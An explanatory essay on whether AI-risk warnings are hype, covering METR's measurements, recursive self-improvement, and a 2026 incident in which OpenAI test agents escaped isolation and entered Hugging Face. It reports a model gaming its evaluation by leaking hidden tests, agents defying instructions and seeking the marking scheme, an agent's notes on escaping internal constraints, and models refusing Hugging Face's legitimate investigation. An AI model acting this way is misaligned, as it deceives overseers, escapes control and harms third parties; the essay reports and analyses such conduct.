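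Laboratories' warnings can also turn out wrong. OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because it didn't know what effects the model would have. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", though he says it taught OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from what happens.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Bender, Hanna and Andreessen all suspect that companies say their own products might kill everyone because talk of disaster makes AI's builders look important. Such warnings may also impress investors and make a company look like the responsible one to buy from. Axios notes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

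The timing makes this more plausible. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for a public share sale when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. According to Parekh, Anthropic filed formally in late October and planned to market the shares until Thanksgiving, so the second essay came out during the sale. A leading company loses little from a slowdown that binds its rivals too, and in the September essay Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

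OpenAI's warnings have similarly involved little sacrifice. In one paper, it called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" but said that nearly all uses of today's AI should face minimal extra regulation. It wanted stricter oversight mainly for systems it hadn't yet built.

The main reply is that fear is bad for business. Axios reports that the laboratories are in "full panic" because the public dislikes AI and despises data centres, and that the latest warnings have led members of Congress to call for new rules and a "kill switch". In August, Altman complained that the industry had talked too much about extinction and lost jobs and had failed to explain the benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). In September, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety worries, according to insider.gr.

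Some of the people who warn about AI also did so when they had nothing to sell. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before he founded Anthropic, and Hinton had already left Google when he signed the 2023 statement. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also treats Amodei's worries as sincere, but says we can still find weaknesses in his message.

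Another reason to listen to laboratory staff, according to Axios, is that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and see early training results months in advance. They may be warning about something real that the rest of us can't see yet. But Axios also describes employees who spend all day looking at AI and their nights and weekends discussing it with people who do the same. These employees could be sincere and still overrate what they have built.

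Private knowledge is also a poor argument to outsiders, who can't tell an honest warning from a sales pitch without seeing the company's evidence. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, could help. He says Anthropic has begun working with them, and Altman has promised to let them into OpenAI.

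## Safety advocates who distrust the laboratories' claims

Many safety advocates don't trust the laboratories' claims about danger. Some measure AI's abilities for themselves. Others think the companies' current models are overrated but fear later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say their case for stopping the development of more powerful AI would stand even if the companies' warnings were all marketing. These views are evidence against the claim that doomers get their beliefs from the industry's marketing.

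### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. One of its main worries is that AI will speed up AI research, so it tries to measure how much AI helps programmers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers earned $150 an hour working on software they already knew well. They had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

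It matters that the programmers defined each task before the coin toss. Earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

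The study was small, and its participants had little to gain from help because they knew their projects so well. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the study doesn't show AI is useless elsewhere or that later models won't help. Its most lasting result is probably the gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they did, because so many claims about AI at work are based on such impressions.

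METR published the result even though it also went against METR's own fears. If AI makes good programmers slower, it is unlikely to set off a runaway improvement in AI.

The slowdown didn't last. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4 per cent faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the programmers who rely on AI most were less willing to take part fully. Some refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

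METR therefore called its data unreliable and began redesigning the study. Critics of AI who still quote METR's finding of a 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about today's tools are ignoring its current view that recent models make programmers materially faster.

### Three answers for one model

METR is best known for measuring AI models' time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 11 hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 11 hours. It doesn't mean the model can do half of that person's job, which also includes meetings, vague instructions and tasks that can't be graded automatically.

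In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it dug out hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

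| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the range in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR refused to call any of these numbers robust, though a company that wanted to impress investors could have quoted 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

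METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't automate AI research. But it based this partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, whose lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review didn't make it change any conclusions. It also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

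METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was easy to see. If OpenAI can spot crude misbehaviour, it would probably also spot something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This worry can be tested, at least in part, even though good behaviour alone would not disprove it. METR says deep access to a company's internal systems would help to settle the matter, but only the companies can grant that access.

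### Does AI research already feed on itself?

David Sacks inferred from close competition between companies that no rapid take-off was happening. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists tried to test for a take-off more directly. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

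They model a loop. A better AI model contributes to research, the research produces more efficient algorithms, and the algorithms make the next model better. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and progress feeds on itself only if that product is more than 1:

- **The return to research.** In the past, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort has gone with about 1 per cent more efficiency. This number is about 1.
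- **The effect of algorithms on ability.** Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score, which makes this number 6.5.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, and nobody knows it.

Progress would feed on itself if each extra point made research about 15 per cent more productive, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. To guess the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, the engineers would have had to become about ten times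 as productive.

The true figure could easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, they typically said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they remembered the trial in which programmers overestimated how much AI had helped them. If the engineers had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be about 4 per cent a point.

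But 9 per cent is also an average, and the latest points may matter more than the early ones. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note that METR (2026) published that month, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

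The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may also weaken. Even a clever researcher needs chips to run experiments. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers say that such agents take only the low-hanging fruit, so they may contribute less once the easy improvements run out. AI might also become much better at tasks that software can check, such as coding and mathematics, but remain mediocre at messier work.

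The note also shows how two people can appear to agree about "recursive self-improvement" while defining it differently. Some, including Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that improves itself with no people involved. It has already begun by Musk's definition but not by Anthropic's.

Measurement can correct a company's claims, but it works badly when the company holds the data. Cunningham and colleagues have to rely on the companies for much of their evidence, including the fourfold gain. They found no data on how much the companies spend on running AI researchers, and they end with a list of figures for the companies to publish.

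### Doubting language models and fearing what comes next

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yann LeCun that language models will never become superintelligent, but still thinks that AI will probably kill everyone.

Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, complains that people constantly treat doubts about language models as an answer to worries about AI in general. One of his examples is the writer Sarah Constantin's explanation of why she wasn't a doomer, which he thinks should have had a different title. She agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it care about human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disagreed only about whether it would come soon and from larger language models.

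In June 2026 he added an apology for the word "plateau", which suggests that language models will stop improving. He compares them to chess programs, which get better with every version and still won't take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter a great deal.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) proposes a test for language models in which an AI must start a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without any human help. Jensen Huang's hypothetical app, which makes money briefly and then closes, would fail this test. In June 2025, Byrnes thought existing AI was nowhere near passing it.

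Byrnes expects something more dangerous because of the human brain. The instructions for building a brain fit into our small genome, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple, undiscovered learning method must exist. Once someone finds it, he thinks, getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of work or less, and training it might take one gaming graphics card. He guesses that this will happen in 5 to 25 years, "but who knows really".

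The brain shows that such a method is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how close anyone is to finding it or how much computing it would need on a chip. Byrnes says his estimate of computing power rests on his own opinions about what the brain does. He concedes that inventors rarely overlook such a profitable idea for years, but says it does happen, as it did with wheels on suitcases.

Byrnes's view leads to unusual advice, since watching large data centres won't stop superintelligence if it needs only one graphics card. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers who want to replace them, because those researchers can say they dislike language models too. By this argument, LeCun's new company is doing more dangerous work than the laboratories LeCun criticises.

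Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate how soon a new method could arrive. On this rule, something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. Language models of the current type are nine years old, so the chance that they go unreplaced for another *t* years is 9 ÷ (9 + *t*). For three years, that is 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that something equally important appears in that time. This is a weak forecast because the rule uses no information about AI, but it does show that a capability beyond the reach of language models need not be decades away.

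### Yudkowsky and Soares on company hype

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't choose an AI's drives directly but train it until it behaves well, and that many different drives could produce the same good behaviour. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably want things nobody intended and would have the means to remove anyone in its way. The argument doesn't depend on how good the latest chatbot is.

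*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, opens with the answer "No." Yudkowsky and Soares see some merit in cynicism about AI executives, and they accuse some of being two-faced. But they argue that we can't infer how a smart machine would behave from a chief executive's motives. The danger may be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable.

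Safety advocates point out that they were warning people before these companies existed. They say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that starting OpenAI was foolish, and advised Dario Amodei against building ever larger models. The computer scientist David Krueger similarly told Canadian MPs, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that fears of extinction go back decades, although chief executives may sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product.

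Yudkowsky and Soares say the laboratories usually play down the danger. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but the concerns he listed for Congress in 2023 included privacy, disinformation and jobs, not extinction. The example is a little selective, because he signed the public statement on extinction risk the same month. Still, it suggests that companies change their message to suit the audience rather than always emphasizing the danger.

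The argument about motives is sound, and it also counts against Marc Andreessen and Huang when they dismiss warnings because of who profits. But avoiding the companies' claims can leave advocates short of evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence, and ask where it is. They have an interest too, since they want to automate software engineering and their critics tell them this will destroy the world. Still, METR's claims are easier to check than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because a trial can contradict them, while an argument about a machine that nobody has built can only be judged on how convincing it is until somebody builds something like it.

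Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that waiting for a full test would mean acting too late. That is a good reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't justify the certainty of their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Marcus's charge against the doomers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, says he isn't a doomer but wants society to work much harder on AI safety. "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot," he writes. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), he accused many doomers of believing the industry's hype and then spreading it.

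Marcus thinks people who announced that AGI was near gave the companies free publicity and helped make them rich. He cites as an example a post by the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent safety campaigner, which he calls absurd. He concedes that the post may not represent all doomers but says it is typical of what he has heard from many. He also blames doomers in part for a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human supervision. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because doomers had helped persuade Washington that the technology was vital to the nation's survival.

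The charge concerns both what doomers believe and what their words caused. The evidence that their words had these effects is thin. There are other possible influences, since companies lobby governments themselves and soldiers can try out the products. Marcus himself attributes the effects to doomers only "perhaps in part".

Some of the better evidence about beliefs comes from a doomer, Byrnes, who guessed in 2025 that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance share the laboratories' expectation that language models will develop smoothly into superintelligence. In 2023 he noticed that many of them claimed to have serious doubts about this but talked and acted as if they had none. These are one insider's impressions, but he has no reason to favour the critics.

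Parts of Marcus's account of the technology now look outdated. In notes from summer 2025, he listed failures at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess, and saw no sign that language models could outcompete scientists or technologists except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". Since then, METR has found that recent models speed up programmers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its model Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time at making decisions in AI research, though that is a company's figure about its own product. Marcus may still be right that forecasts of AGI within two or three years of that summer were laughable, since that period runs to 2028.

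Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, accepts part of this criticism but rejects the conclusion that others draw from it. Phillips explains that the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people who sell it. Marcus cites the story of the boy who cried wolf because he fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives, and Phillips, who also cites it, adds that the story did have a real wolf.

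METR has a related problem, because its careful measurements can also serve as advertising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses METR's time horizons, which Anthropic says double roughly every four months, to argue that self-building AI should be taken seriously. The chart of these time horizons is easier to copy than its caveats. It covers software tasks, counts a 50% success rate as success, and becomes unreliable for the longest tasks, which make the most impressive headlines. METR can't control how others use the chart, but anyone who has seen only the chart is probably more confident in AI's abilities than METR is.

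### What they share with the boosters

| Question | METR | Byrnes | Marcus | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Silent: measures software tasks, not skilled work in general | Denies: impressive, but can't run a large project alone | Denies: "manifestly unreliable" | Silent: their case concerns later systems |
| Timing | Silent: can't rule out a rapid acceleration | Silent: 5 to 25 years | Silent: rejects two to three years | Silent: no date |
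| Upper limit | Silent | Affirms | Silent: expects "true AGI" but sets no limit | Affirms |
| Goals | Affirms: models already cheat and hide it | Affirms | Silent | Affirms |
| Control | Affirms: a growing danger as models improve | Affirms | Silent: worries more about misuse and unreliable AI | Affirms |
| Size of effect | Silent | Affirms: it will radically change the world | Silent | Affirms: everyone dies |

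Byrnes and Marcus are closer to LeCun than to Andreessen or Huang in their views of what AI can do now. No one in the table agrees with a booster who says that today's chatbots are as smart as a person.

None of these safety advocates says that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, though Byrnes's range includes that possibility. The boosters Andreessen and Huang say it is already here. Bender's description of doomers as people who think AI is "imminent" therefore fits these boosters better than it fits these safety advocates.

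Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares do agree with LeCun, Huang and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon that machines can far surpass people. Byrnes bases this belief on the brain, and Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing for it before OpenAI existed, so it didn't come from a product launch. The belief could still be false, but evidence that chatbots are overrated wouldn't disprove it.

These advocates disagree with the boosters about goals and control. Andreessen, LeCun and Huang expect people to stay in charge. METR treats losing control as a danger that grows as models improve, and Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares think that we will lose control by default.

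Marcus shares the fewest assumptions with the boosters and does not address most of the questions that divide them from the doomers. His greatest worry about AI in 2026 is that governments will trust it in war before it works.

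## The 2026 agent break-ins and the warnings that followed, as each camp read them

Most arguments about losing control of AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both camps a real event to argue about.

### From July to September

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It meant to keep them isolated, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems. Reuters, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, reported that they were loose for almost a week before anyone caught them. METR investigated and said in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI published a technical report the same month. Phillips writes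 that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that some of their models had escaped during tests.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after about four months. On X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

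On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Earlier that month Trump had posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

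People who accept all of this can still disagree about what the agents were able to do, whether they acted on goals of their own, and who failed to control them.

### Was the alarm a sales pitch?

The British socialist writer Richard Seymour wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit", and that "techbros" had spent more than a decade claiming such things "as a PR game". Phillips quotes him in Jacobin to disagree with him. Seymour's post is only about why people give warnings, not what the agents did or whose fault it was. The timing also weakens his explanation, because these warnings are older than the companies.

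Other people made the same charge about the break-in itself. When a Platformer writer posted about it on Bluesky in July, one user called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". His article, *A big week for AI denialism*, dismisses this as ridiculous. OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, the company had taken days to notice, and the police had become involved. The article allows that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are, but doubts that this was worth the damage. The writer has a possible conflict of interest because his fiancé works at Anthropic.

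If the break-in was a marketing stunt, it had drawbacks for OpenAI. Sam Altman said the company had paused training because of it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, counts the pause as evidence against the stunt theory, though he promises to "eat crow" if OpenAI turns out to have needed the pause anyway. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

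Coxon expected to be accused of marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the thread, which Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes at length. He said that executives express their fears privately but tone them down for the press. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. She also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. This makes it hard to believe that Coxon's warning was a marketing stunt, but it shows only that he and his colleagues are sincere.

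Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, thinks the technology companies have promoted the myth of "super-smart men" so successfully that they now believe it themselves. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on the same danger in 2014. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who thinks that regulating for "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing "the technology in front of us".

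Stilgoe's objection was stronger before July. Rules for agents that break into other companies' computers now address existing technology, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. But the objection still applies to some of the proposed remedies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, for example, plan a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, which nobody has built, though Elon Musk claims otherwise.

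Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI would kill literally everyone. "What's the mechanism?" he wrote. "A robot sets up a secret lab where it makes a deadly virus?" His objection is about what AI could do. The scenario *AI 2027* describes something close to his guess. In one of its endings, an AI covers the prairies with factories, quietly infects almost everyone with engineered germs, and then sets them off. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the passage at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) because he thinks it is absurd. The break-in is weak evidence for either side, since getting into a company's servers is very different from building a biological weapon.

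### Hype and risk together

Phillips writes for the same left-wing readers as Seymour and Robinson. He admits that suspicion of hype is reasonable after cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom, such as those about the Y2K bug, didn't come true. But he argues that people still need to look at the evidence.

Phillips's evidence is that many of those asking for stronger precautions don't profit from AI. He names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the danger to the systems banks depend on, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government agency that now concentrates on risks such as cyberwarfare. He also says you can think AI is more dangerous than the sceptics allow without finding extinction especially plausible.

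This is a good reply to the claim that the alarm is all marketing. But it supports a more modest conclusion than Coxon's, because a central banker who fears an attack on payment systems is worried about something human hackers already attempt. Phillips seems content with the more modest conclusion, which is enough to justify regulation.

### Did the agents do what they were told?

Yann LeCun thinks the agents only did as they were told, and a Bluesky user similarly told Platformer that "the only intent comes from the prompt". Taken literally, this is wrong. Phillips points out that the agents were explicitly told not to go online, and Alexander notes that the test instructions were to solve its problems by "the intended method".

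LeCun's claim makes more sense as a claim about incentives. David Spies, whose analysis Alexander reprints, looked at how the test worked. Each problem gave an agent a known weakness and asked it to use that weakness to attack a system. But systems often have more than one weakness, so an agent could succeed in a way the designers hadn't planned, and another AI would mark the answer as a failure.

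If an agent finds two ways to solve a problem and can't tell which one the designers had in mind, it will fail half the time by guessing, but it can pass every time if it finds out how the marking works. An agent that developers have trained to get high scores therefore has a reason to look for the marking scheme, which fits what METR found.

Alexander concludes that the agents disobeyed their instructions and did what their training rewarded, "which is the whole problem". The Platformer columnist similarly says that OpenAI is responsible for its models but doesn't fully control them.

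Much of this argument depends on whether "goals of their own" means intermediate goals or final ones. The agents chose some of their own intermediate goals, since nobody asked them to enter Hugging Face. There is no good evidence that they chose their final goal, since OpenAI gave them the goal of passing the test. David Sacks's remark in 2025 that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives is therefore out of date for intermediate goals but may still be right for final ones. But doomers can make their case with intermediate goals alone. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot is told to fetch coffee, and the danger comes from what it does to get it.

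Another report sounds more like an agent pursuing an aim of its own. Three unnamed people told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters couldn't establish any connection with the break-in, and the notes could also be another way to score well on some task.

Some of the most careful statements came from safety advocates. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, disagreed that the break-in proved today's alignment methods don't work. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't used those methods on some of the models involved, which would mean the incident couldn't show whether they work. He worried that people on his own side would overclaim and then "look foolish". Alexander replied that Shlegeris was guessing about the methods, since OpenAI had said only that the models lacked the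 filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous hacking.

Beth Barnes of METR gave OpenAI some credit for testing models with few safeguards, which is risky for the company but shows everyone else what such models can do. She also credited it with not training its models on their own written reasoning, because such training might have taught them to hide bad intentions. Her praise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safety movement exists to spread panic.

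### Whose fault it was

Like LeCun, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the company, calling the break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management", Forlini reports. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) also blames the company, but for a different reason. Korman discusses another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He argues that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the laboratories are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

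The practical advice that follows is to improve security, which doomers also want. They would disagree with Korman about whether better security will still be enough for agents much more capable than today's.

Some boosters concluded that more AI was needed. Hugging Face said that the best American models had refused to help it investigate because their safeguards mistook its requests for hacking, so it had used a Chinese open source model. Soon afterwards Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's writer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Alexander adds that the Chinese model only read through the records after the attack, rather than helping to stop it, and failed to identify the attacker. OpenAI later worked out that its own agents were responsible.

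People who read the break-ins this way accept what the agents could do and treat it as a reason to spread the technology. Their argument has some merit, since defenders do need good tools. But the owners of an open model can't recall it once people have downloaded it, as Nvidia's own coalition admitted in a letter, so attackers would have it too.

If Alexander describes him fairly, Tyler Cowen was calmer and took some comfort from how little harm the attack had done. Alexander compared this to concluding that a hurricane is harmless because its first cloud brings only light rain. He is right that one mild case can't show how bad later ones will be. But we know hurricanes get worse towards the centre because people have measured many of them. Nobody has that kind of record for rogue agents, and defences may improve along with the agents.

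| Who | What the agents could do | Goals of their own | Who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour | Silent | Silent | Silent: his target is the people giving warnings |
| Ball | Doesn't dispute: AI can do serious damage in the wrong hands | Sceptical: rebellious machines are an old story | An industry that sets the terms of debate |
| Phillips | Accepts | Says they defied explicit instructions | Companies, with too few rules |
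| Korman | Accepts | Disputes the "machine god" | Laboratories distracted by that idea |
| LeCun | Accepts the break-in, but thinks the models are limited | Disputes | OpenAI, through bad security |
| Alexander | Accepts, and expects worse | Says they followed their training against their instructions | OpenAI, through its training |
| Shlegeris | Accepts | Leaves open | Perhaps OpenAI, by skipping alignment training |

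### Who pushed the backlash?

Many replies to Coxon were about the people giving the warnings. According to Constantin, a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's post as a "doom loop". The White House reposted a Pentagon account's line that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and said its followers in the labs suffered from "paranoia".

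Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the message, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and saying that existing liability laws are enough. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Only the last of these four is an argument about AI, and it assumes that AI may do harm, since liability laws exist to deal with harm.

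Johnston says much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and their political allies. He names Marc Andreessen's firm a16z, the *All-In* podcast, and the campaign groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think safety fears are industry hype.

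His data support the claim that people with a stake in AI joined in loudly. They are weaker evidence that those people caused the backlash, because he started with accounts already promoting it, and the data don't show how much of the backlash came from those accounts. The sudden increase doesn't prove coordination either, since a post with 173 million views would make everyone argue more. If someone used the same method on posts that warn about AI, they would probably find many people paid by safety charities. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and says that the accusation of running a paid campaign fits both sides.

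The evidence about money is firmer. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, links to a New York Times report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. So one of the groups on Johnston's list received money from the top of the AI industry, then lost a further donation as the argument intensified. None of this shows whether the group's arguments are right.

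### Who had changed their minds by December

None of the prominent people who call AI a tool or say it will stay under control publicly changed their minds about that.

LeCun came closest to conceding something, though about what AI can do rather than whether people can control it. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that on 12 October he told a meeting in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, and that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. He also said that it only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. In 2025 he had said that language models could do nothing else, so this was a large exception, and he made it five weeks before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On control, he repeated that AI will improve gradually, and said that with proper standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft.

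Jensen Huang, who had signed the White House accord, told Congress in early December that "America must win the global AI competition", according to the L.A. Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). Altman, who had said in July that the break-in was the first security incident he felt "viscerally", now described setbacks as part of the journey and said that "huge value is being created".

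Pinker was sceptical of AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and remained so in late November. In September he had published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), with a summary saying that the dangers of AI are real but that doomerism may be counterproductive. Pinker argued there that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass us. Neither argument relied on the break-in. Pinker's point about experiments, which resembles Dario Amodei's point about clinical trials, is a reason to expect a slower take-off, but it doesn't show that machines can't surpass us.

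The July attack may have changed so few minds because both sides would have expected it. LeCun thinks that agents get out of badly built sandboxes, and doomers think that agents will do surprising things to reach a goal. It would tell us more if agents escaped from a sandbox that LeCun had examined and called sound.

Some politicians did change their positions. Axios reported that Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

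The largest changes in forecasts were among people who were already worried. In *AI #194*, from November, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline scenario, and that Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano's view is surprising because he argued in 2018 for a gradual take-off. Mowshowitz says their forecasts changed because of a METR report on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, so the break-ins weren't the main reason.

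Mowshowitz thinks people have changed their forecasts too much, and that we should also be prepared for things to look mostly normal in 2029. He expects critics to declare the worriers discredited if 2027 passes quietly. That would be unfair to anyone who gave disaster a small probability. If one person says there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and another says 1 per cent, a year without disaster favours the second by only 99 to 90. A quiet 2027 would count more against Kokotajlo, because he has named 2027 as his expected year.

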